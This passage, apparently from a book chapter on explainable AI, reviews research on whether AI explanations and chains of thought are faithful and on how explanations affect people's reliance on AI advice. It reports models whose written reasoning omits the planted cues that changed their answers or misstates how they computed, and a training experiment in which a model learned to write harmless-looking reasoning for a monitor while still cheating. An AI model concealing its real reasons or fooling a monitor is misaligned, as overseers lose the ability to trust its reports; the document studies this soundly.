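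Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the computation, so a determined enough critic can find a case where it goes wrong. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input.

### Networks trained to sound like people

Researchers were training networks to give human-sounding reasons before language models became common. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a person had performed it. They tried this with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river.

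For a later version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected explanations from people playing the game. After each move the game paused for ten seconds while the player gave a reason aloud, and a speech-recognition program transcribed it. A neural network then learned to translate a description of the board and the latest move into a sentence like the players' explanations. For one of the agent's moves it produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

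The network that generated this sentence had no part in choosing the move. The agent had learned by trial and error which moves tend to work in which situations, and it could do this without ever planning to reach a log. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales need not reveal the real decision process. They accepted this to get explanations that are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand.

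One version of their network received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog as input, which is enough for an agent to learn to play well. Another received the whole board, so its rationales could mention a log that an agent limited to the smaller area could not observe. Participants preferred more detailed rationales where the situation allowed, and the whole-board version was designed to produce these.

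Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, defends the approach by comparing the rationales to the stories people make up afterwards about their own behaviour. Others accept these stories without taking them as exact accounts. Riedl, who worked on the Frogger study, writes that the rationales increased non-experts' trust and comfort. But the network that writes the rationales would presumably produce equally fluent ones for a worse agent, so this trust would be unwarranted in the sense discussed earlier. Riedl does not settle when it is appropriate to use one opaque network to explain another.

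### Reasons written before the answer

A language model also learns from human text what reasons look like, but it can write reasons before it answers. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. Each piece of text the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. Developers of "reasoning models" use reinforcement learning to train them to write long chains of thought. There is more reason to think these are faithful than the Frogger sentences, which came after the move.

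An agent's explanations in its own words can still be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. When the researchers traced its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

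Models also misdescribe what they have already done. Asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku partly relied on something like a memorised table for adding numbers of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school, which is a plausible method but not the one it had used.

Barez and colleagues attribute such cases partly to how these networks compute. Several processes can run in parallel and lead to the same answer, but a written explanation presents only one line of reasoning. In one test, researchers deleted the correct step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning, and the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144, so its answer didn't depend on that step.

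They also examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on them as accounts of the model's real reasoning. Among 35 papers on medicine, 14 did. The overall figure is approximate because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts, but the researchers checked the papers on medicine and other high-stakes fields more closely.

### Planting a cue

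Researchers can test for one kind of unfaithfulness without looking inside the model:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, but add a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to C, they assume that the cue caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue as a reason for the answer.

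Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Instead, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

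In 2025, Anthropic used six types of cue to test whether reasoning models mention the cues that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue also tended to be longer, so readers can't take length as a sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, for a total of 41,832 runs with and without cues. The five cues made of added text changed an answer 10,276 times, and the models mentioned the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear advantage for larger models.

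| Cue (from Young) | Answers changed | Cue mentioned as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

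These figures depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. For the table, another language model decided whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave rates of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. Much of the difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds.

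The wording of the test also affects the results. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and Young reported 74.8%. Young's cues were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have changed in the meantime. In all of these studies, reasoning models often left out a cue that changed their answer, but the rate for a single model varied between studies.

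Some of the switches may not be due to the cue, because a model can change its answer between runs for other reasons. Young's sixth cue, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers. If chance alone can produce that many switches, up to 186 of the 650 in the table's first row may also be due to chance. Leaving out all 186 would raise the rate for that row from 35.5% to about 50%, which is still low.

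People who work with an agent often see only its final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young searched the reasoning texts and the answers for words connected with the cue and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that they have learned to write short, tidy answers, and a keyword search can't distinguish the two. Either way, a loan officer who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the cue.

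A model that mentions every planted cue could still be unfaithful in other ways. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no cues added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter.

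Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and the reward depended partly on the monitor's verdict. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

A person who knows an agent's real reasons should be able to predict what it will do in a slightly different case. Shailya and colleagues describe a test built on this idea, called counterfactual simulatability:

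1. The agent answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A tester changes the question in ways for which the explanation implies a particular answer.
3. Readers of the explanation predict the agent's answers to the altered questions.
4. The agent answers them, and the tester counts how many predictions were right.

Suppose an assistant built around the small credit network refuses a loan and writes that it approves applicants only if their income exceeds their debt by at least 0.25. A tester might try these altered applications.

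| Income, debt | Prediction from the explanation | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.40 | approve | approve (score 0.10) |
| 0.60, 0.45 | refuse | refuse (score −0.20) |
| 0.50, 0.20 | approve | approve (score 0.10) |
| 0.95, 0.65 | approve | refuse (score −0.05) |

The reader predicts three out of four decisions correctly. If the tester had tried only debts below 0.5, the reader would have got them all right, and nobody would have noticed that the explanation leaves out the extra penalty for high debt. The tester also needs a comparison group that predicts without the explanation. If people get 70% of predictions right using common sense alone and 72% with the explanation, they have learned very little about the agent from it.

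An unfaithful explanation can pass this test. A reader who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying digits will correctly predict its answer to almost any short sum, because carrying gives the right answer and the model usually does too. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know what the agent will do, but a developer who wants to know where the agent might fail needs a faithful explanation, because a memorised table and a general method fail on different sums.

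### When an incomplete explanation is still useful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, in reply to critics, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. Barez and colleagues accept part of this. They don't require a chain of thought to report every internal computation, only the important causes, and they recommend continuing to use it for communication and monitoring. But they object to treating it as sufficient evidence of how the model reached its answer.

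An omission matters less if the reader can check the claims that remain. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm long. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. It may have recalled the answer from its training data, but anyone can still verify the steps, and they prove that the perimeter is 30 cm.

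The loan officer can likewise look for the payslip when the assistant reports that income is unconfirmed. If the assistant reports that it gave no weight to the applicant's postcode, she can't verify this by reading the documents, because the claim is about the assistant rather than the applicant. She would have to change the postcode and run the assessment again, much as AXIS reruns a drive with one car removed.

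Checking each claim also doesn't show why the agent chose those claims. If a planted cue pushes an agent toward refusing an application, the agent could list five real weaknesses and leave out the strengths, and every item would pass the check. A reader can guard against this by also asking for the best case for approval. All of this helps only if people check, and fluent text may make them less inclined to.

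### Explanation as an exchange

The officer can also reply. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules for a conversation in which a person and a machine each give a prediction and an explanation for the same case. Each compares the other's prediction and explanation with its own and attaches a tag to its reply.

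| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| **Predictions differ** | Revise or refute | Reject |

When the replying agent has a choice, it tries to learn from the message. It replies with "revise" if its updated prediction and explanation agree with the message, and with "refute" if they don't. Either way, it sends its current prediction and explanation along with the tag.

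Suppose the assistant first recommends refusal because of the applicant's short credit history. The officer would also refuse, but because the income is unconfirmed, and she sees no reason to change her mind. She agrees with the prediction but not the explanation, so her tag is "refute". The assistant updates its model and recommends refusal because of the unconfirmed income, with the tag "revise". The officer now agrees with both, so she ratifies them and ends the session.

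Baskar and colleagues call a session intelligible for one side if that side ratified or revised at least once and never rejected. The officer refuted once and then ratified, so the session was intelligible for her. The assistant revised, so the session was also intelligible for the assistant, and therefore two-way intelligible.

| What happens after the machine's opening message | Intelligible for |
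|---|---|
| The person revises, the machine ratifies | Both |
| The person refutes, the machine refutes, and so on | Neither |
| The person refutes, the machine revises but still gives a nonsensical reason, the person refutes again | The machine only |
| The person rejects | Neither |

This meaning of "intelligible" is narrower than the usual one, and it can exclude people who understood the explanation. Baskar and colleagues applied their tags to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays. They counted 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections, and only the ratifications counted as intelligible for the radiologist. In one of the other exchanges, the radiologist pointed out that the explanation had overlooked a cloudy area in the upper right lung, which is hard to do without understanding the explanation. They exclude such cases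 because the tag alone doesn't show whether someone saw the error or couldn't follow the argument.

They prove that a session must end if both sides apply the same standard for when predictions and explanations agree, and if the rules limit how often either side can repeat the same tag. Without that limit, two participants could refute each other forever. They also show that two-way intelligibility fits some common-sense criteria, such as that an explanation is intelligible to a person if it improves her performance. But when someone revises during a session, the proof assumes that the revision is an improvement.

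PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results, shows how well such exchanges can work. Whenever a pathologist refuted an interpretation, the program added or changed a rule. Within about 120 working days it had 950 rules, and in about 92% of cases both its conclusion and its reason were right. But PEIRS's explanations were the rules that had produced its conclusions, so correcting an explanation changed how the program reached its conclusions. A language model can change its explanation without a comparable change in how it reaches its conclusions.

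### Trials with a language model

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tried the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the model diagnosed 20 X-rays, with a database of expert reports in place of a human. In the other, it proposed ways to make 20 drug molecules and discussed them with a chemist from the research team. Two chemists with different levels of training then repeated the drug task. Each session was limited to ten messages.

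| Sessions of 20 (Mestha and colleagues) | X-rays, database | Drugs, team chemist | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible for the human side | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Intelligible for the model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

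The protocol made the high numbers in the first three rows easier to reach. Mestha and colleagues changed the rules so that neither side could reject until a set number of messages had passed, which gave a session more chances to count as intelligible. A refutation also includes the sender's prediction and explanation, so the model could reach agreement by repeating what it had just read.

Some evidence suggests that it did more than that. In the controlled trials, the model could revise only if doing so improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its performance on test data rose as sessions got longer. The researchers dropped this safeguard in the sessions with the two chemists and found that the model could treat a chemist's feedback as intelligible without performing any better. The tags would be the same whether a model learned from objections or simply gave way to all of them.

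The teaching went mostly in one direction. The zero for X-rays was inevitable because the database's answers were fixed. The chemists could have revised their views, and may have done so in sessions where they also refuted something, but the fourth row wouldn't count those sessions. Still, the trials provide no clear example of a person learning from the model's explanation, and the researchers did not measure whether the chemists' work improved.

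The protocol also doesn't test faithfulness. It compares the agent's explanation with the person's, so agreement shows that the person finds the reasons acceptable, which is closer to plausibility. If the applicant's postcode determined the assistant's recommendation, the officer could still ratify an explanation about unconfirmed income, and every tag would be correct. To check whether the revision changed more than the wording, she would have to give the assistant the same application with payslips attached, then with a different postcode, and see which change affects its recommendation.

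## What experiments show about explanations and reliance

A loan officer can accept every reason an AI agent gives and still make a worse decision than she would have made alone. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing people's decisions with and without them. The more informative experiments also separate cases where the agent is right from cases where it is wrong.

### Two rates of reliance

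In most of these experiments, a person answers a question, sees the agent's answer, and then gives a final answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures of reliance. The switch rate is how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to the agent's correct answer. The hold rate is how often people whose first answer is right keep it when the agent is wrong.

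$$\text{switch rate}=\frac{\text{starts wrong, agent right, ends right}}{\text{starts wrong, agent right}}$$

$$\text{hold rate}=\frac{\text{starts right, agent wrong, ends right}}{\text{starts right, agent wrong}}$$

Researchers usually call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Neither rate counts cases in which the person and the AI are both right from the start, because a person who accepts the advice in those cases may not have judged it at all.

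Suppose the loan officer and the network assess the same 100 applications, and we know the right answer to each.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 55 | 25 |
| **Network wrong** | 15 | 5 |

Alone, the officer gets 70 right and the network 80. If she keeps her answer whenever they are both right, and stays wrong whenever they are both wrong, then with switch rate $s$ and hold rate $h$ the two together get

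$$55 + 25s + 15h$$

right.

| | Switch rate | Hold rate | Right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 79 |
| An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive | 0.8 | 0.4 | 81 |
| An explanation that helps her tell good advice from bad | 0.8 | 0.8 | 87 |
| She always follows the network | 1 | 0 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the team's score from just below the network's to just above it. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, this would look like a success, although the officer now catches fewer of the network's mistakes. The score rises because only the network is right in 25 cases, while only the officer is right in 15. If we swap those numbers, so that she is the better judge, the same change in her behaviour lowers the team's score from 79 to 77.

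### Why a trust questionnaire isn't enough

A questionnaire usually produces one score for how much a person trusts the agent as a whole. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants with higher scores agreed with the agent's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even if the scores predicted agreement perfectly, they would show only how often people follow an agent, not whether they follow it in the right cases.

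In the same experiment, people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to trust the system slightly less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An explanation that got more people to check could therefore lower the trust score and improve their decisions.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a similar gap when 20 professionals did a data analysis task with an agent. Those who had reported more trust beforehand were much more confident in the result afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. One participant, a designer who knew little about data science, relied on the agent without trusting it. She felt uncomfortable asking it to do something she couldn't do herself, but saw no alternative.

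### What explanations add to a recommendation

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an agent explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each of these experiments the agent alone would have done better than the person and agent together.

| Task in earlier experiments (collected by Bansal and colleagues) | Person alone | Agent alone | Team |
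|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

For the hotel reviews, there must be about 36 more cases per 100 where only the agent is right than where only the person is. So anything that makes people follow the agent more often will tend to raise the score, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

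Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the agent was about as accurate as the participants, so that nobody could do especially well by always following it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone in the assisted groups saw the agent's recommendation, and some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Some explanations came from the agent and others from human experts.

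In every assisted group, people working with the agent did better than either people or the agent alone. But explanations helped no more than showing the agent's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the agent was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations closer to the contrastive kind. In a pilot with beer reviews, 50 people saw only the words that supported the agent's verdict, and another 50 also saw the words that supported the opposite verdict. The second group was less inclined to follow wrong advice, presumably because the extra words reminded them of the alternative, but they didn't get more answers right overall. The main experiment included an adaptive version that explained the runner-up only when the agent was unsure, and this made no significant difference to accuracy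 either. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the findings on contrastive explanations as inconsistent.

Later experiments have repeated much of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations increased the researchers' overall measure of appropriate reliance, as they had predicted, but they warn that this isn't evidence that explanations helped anyone tell correct advice from incorrect.

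*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measured reliance with the switch and hold rates. With explanations that included example cases, the switch rate was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations that listed important features, but the hold rate was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. This pattern resembles that of the persuasive explanation in the loan officer's table, although the intervals are so wide that the effects could be trivial or very large.

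Something similar may happen when experienced people judge real proposals. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes a study in which 228 evaluators with relevant experience judged almost 50 entries in an innovation competition at MIT. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationale could make the recommendation more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate. Okoone's article is a second-hand account, so it deserves less weight than the other experiments. The study also measured accuracy against the opinion of four human experts, who could be wrong about which proposals were promising.

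*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Various interventions, including explanations, improved it in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. A meta-analysis such as *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) can pool many results, but if those results are team accuracies, their average can't show whether explanations made people more discerning or merely more compliant.

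### Puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations, although the researchers first presented their results as a warning. It reports three experiments. In the first, 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the agent's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the agent.

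| Average (Cohen and colleagues, first experiment) | Alone | After the agent's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The agent's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence and did nothing for their accuracy.

In the second experiment, 100 people each solved ten such puzzles, in five groups of 20. One group had no help. The others saw an agent's answer, which was right for six of the ten puzzles, either alone or with one of three additions: a language model's explanation, a heatmap, or the agent's probability for each possible answer. People without help got 24.6% right, and the four assisted groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Those who read the language model's explanations corrected 13 of 80 wrong recommendations, while those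 who saw probabilities corrected 30.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Cohen and colleagues called this a "persuasion paradox" and argued that written explanations can increase people's confidence and reliance without improving the team's performance, and in some cases can harm it. The August revision has a more neutral title and makes weaker claims. Differences in how often people corrected the agent were not statistically significant ($p = 0.055$), nor were differences in accuracy among the four assisted groups. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it neither establishes the harm nor rules it out.

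The comparison has another weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers for the group that read its explanations, while DCNet, a different network, supplied them for the groups with heatmaps and probabilities. Each group also had its own selection of puzzles. The people who saw probabilities may have corrected more mistakes because DCNet's mistakes were easier to spot.

In the third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each. ChatGPT-5 supplied the recommendations, and six of the ten were again correct.

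| Help received (Cohen and colleagues, LSAT) | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Someone who always followed the agent would have scored 60%. Only the participants who read the language model's explanations scored higher. They were also the best at correcting wrong advice, so they weren't simply more compliant. The accuracy result is more reliable than the correction result, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistics for both, probably by mistake. No group answered the LSAT questions without an agent, so the experiment can't show whether these participants did better than they would have alone.

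### Why the results conflict

Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on the LSAT, while Cohen and colleagues found a large one. The difference comes mostly from the language model's explanations. Both studies used the same type of question and the same expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from the earlier study, and their results with the expert explanations roughly agree. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the expert explanations raised accuracy by seven percentage points over the agent's answer alone, which could well be chance in groups of 20.

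In the April version, Cohen and colleagues suggested that written explanations suit verbal tasks. Readers can use a paragraph about an argument as it is, but they have to turn a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. That may be part of the reason, but the experts' explanations were also written, and they helped much less. Another possible reason is that the prompt told ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options in a sentence or two, so readers could compare the case for the recommended answer with the case for each of the others.

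The result also depends on what researchers compare explanations with. Someone who sees only the agent's answer cannot tell a confident recommendation from a guess, so almost any extra information might help. Bansal and colleagues set a harder test by comparing explanations with the agent's confidence. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, probabilities were a weak baseline because ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right.

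In the puzzles, by contrast, DCNet's probabilities did reflect how often it was right, but the participants who saw them didn't make full use of them. These participants got 60.5% right. They would have got 69.5% right if they had taken the agent's answer whenever the probabilities of its top two answers were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept their own.

The choice of test cases can even decide whether an explanation seems to help or harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the following of correct advice by 4.7 percentage points and lowered the overriding of wrong advice by 2.3. If we take both figures at face value and the agent is right 80% of the time, the share of good decisions rises by

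$$0.8 \times 4.7 - 0.2 \times 2.3 = 3.3$$

percentage points. If the agent is right only 30% of the time, the share falls by 0.2 points. The participants' behaviour is the same in both calculations. Experiments that report the results for correct and incorrect advice separately avoid this problem, and anyone can then work out what the explanation would do with a better or worse agent.

### Whether a person can check the answer

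In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations rarely led to appropriate reliance or to a team that performed better than either member alone. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the agent's answer, which could explain much of this pattern. Many of the disappointing experiments used feature-importance scores, which show what influenced the agent's answer but not whether the answer was right.

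Finding the way out of a maze, for example, may take several minutes, but if the agent draws its route, anyone can see whether the line passes through a wall. The explanation "The exit is on the left because of the shape of the north-east corner" might accurately describe a network's computation, but the person would still have to solve the whole maze to check the answer.

A loan officer can compare a claim about income with the payslip, but nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay. If the network has the facts right but misjudges the risk, its explanation may give her nothing to check. Fok and Weld's condition therefore suggests that explanations will help less with forecasts than with logic questions, whose answers a careful reader can work out from the text.

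*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about explanations that people can check. In the quiz tournament it describes, 23 experienced players competed in teams alongside 16 agents built by entrants in an open competition. In one part of each game, the human players on a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final joint answer. The players' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%.

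When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned their own wrong answers 12% more often. A player can check such an explanation against the question in a few seconds. In one case, a team and one of its agents had the same wrong answer, and the agent was 95% confident. The other agent was only 80% confident but cited the text of the question, and the players switched to its correct answer.

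However, players didn't always rely on the features that best indicated a right answer. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the agent was right and whether the players chose its answer. Understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were among the best signs that an agent was right (76% and 72% of predictions correct). The players' choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or used similar wording (66%). Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both the agent's correctness and the players' choices.

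These are correlations, and agents may cite clues more often on easier questions. Explanations also seem to have played a small part in teams' decisions. When teams revised their answers, they cited agreement between the agents in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in only 4.4%. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one agent endorsed a team's wrong answer and the other offered the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

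Gor and colleagues put the overall rate of such missed opportunities at 3.9%, and the rate at which players gave up a right answer for a wrong one at 1.7%. The 1.7% doesn't measure how often players gave in when agents disagreed with them, because it is a share of all the cases in which players started right, including those in which the agents agreed. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, players abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time.

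### What checking costs

Even if an explanation makes an answer checkable, people may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is partly a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by it. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough.

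Suppose an agent is wrong in one case out of five, and each uncaught mistake takes the officer 30 minutes to fix later. A full check catches every mistake but takes ten minutes, and it saves her an average of only $0.2 \times 30 = 6$ minutes per case, so it isn't worth doing. If an explanation directs her to the relevant page of the file and cuts the check to three minutes, the check becomes worth doing. But if an explanation takes three minutes to read and reveals only one mistake in four, it saves her an average of a minute and a half of later work, and she would be right to skip it.

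The stakes matter just as much. If a mistake took two hours to put right, the full check would save 24 minutes per case, and she should do it even without an explanation. Many experiments pay participants a small amount per correct answer, so the results may overstate how readily a doctor or a judge would accept an agent's word. On the other hand, a doctor has more cases waiting than an online worker does, and her time costs more.

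People can also overlook mistakes because finding them requires comparing two things that they would normally read separately. After their main task, the professionals studied by Ma and colleagues looked for planted errors in an analysis, this time without AI. More than half of them found most of the errors that were visible in the text itself, and 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use a certain tool. But nobody noticed a mismatch between the figures and the discussion, which each looked reasonable by itself. The analysis reported correlations of almost zero and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean.

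Asking the agent to check its own work takes little effort, but it may not help. During the main task, two of the professionals tried this, one by having agents criticise each other and the other by asking whether the work met all the requirements. Both produced complete work, but neither discovered that the central result was meaningless.

### What expertise adds

In the main task set by Ma and colleagues, participants had 30 minutes to predict which employees would leave a company, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information. If they gave the agent the instructions and accepted the result, it typically built the substitute from the same columns it then used for the prediction. This is like a bank defining bad borrowers as people with low incomes, then reporting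 that income predicts bad borrowers with over 90% accuracy.

Of the 15 people who produced a working model, 11 had this flaw in theirs and didn't notice it. Four of those 11 were experts by the study's measure. Expertise did help somewhat, since the only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the flaw were data scientists. Afterwards, experts could answer an average of 51% of the questions about their own analysis, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts, who had left nearly all of the work to the agent, scored zero.

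| Average (Ma and colleagues) | People who understood their analysis well | People who understood it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | 11 |
| How complete the work was | 30.4% | 76.1% |
| How valid it was | 62% | 51% |

The difference in completeness was significant, but the difference in validity wasn't. With a 30-minute limit, people apparently had to choose between producing the analysis and understanding it. They also weren't fully aware of how they would choose. Before the task, novices rated how involved they usually are when they work with an agent. During it, they were on average about one level less involved on a five-level scale. Some of this gap may be due to the unfamiliar task rather than poor self-knowledge.

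Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. All 20 participants came from one company, they had to think aloud as they worked, and the researchers didn't vary whether the agent explained itself. The study does show that a person may need technical knowledge to use an explanation. If the agent had written "I built the substitute from these columns and used the same columns to predict it", a data scientist would probably have recognised the problem, but a designer might have carried on.

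People who know a subject well aren't necessarily good at using an agent. In the quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues found that the teams with the best balance between too much and too little reliance had middling quiz ability. Some strong teams ignored good advice, and some weak ones accepted bad advice. Most laboratory experiments can't detect such differences because all the participants are beginners. Only two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed involved people with experience of the subject or of AI.

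The quiz teams also had to decide when to let an agent act without review. In another part of each game, an agent could answer for the team before anyone had seen its answer, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Players could prevent this only by muting the agent in advance. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, and together they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted an agent at the best moment only 9% of the time, and in 73% of cases they muted it too late, when it might already have lost them points.

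No explanation could have helped with that decision, since the players had to make it before the agent said anything. They had to go by the agent's record, and they got better at this kind of judgement with practice. When the two agents disagreed about a question and one of them was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% by the end. Gor and colleagues take this as evidence that the players learned to tell good answers from bad ones. The players found out within a minute or so whether an agent had been right. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so she can't count on learning as quickly from experience.

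## When the team does better than either partner alone

The quiz players got more answers right with their agents than without them, but a team can manage that and still do worse than its agent would alone. Complementary performance is the stricter standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it using losses, where a loss $L$ measures how far a set of decisions falls short of the truth:

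$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{agent}})$$

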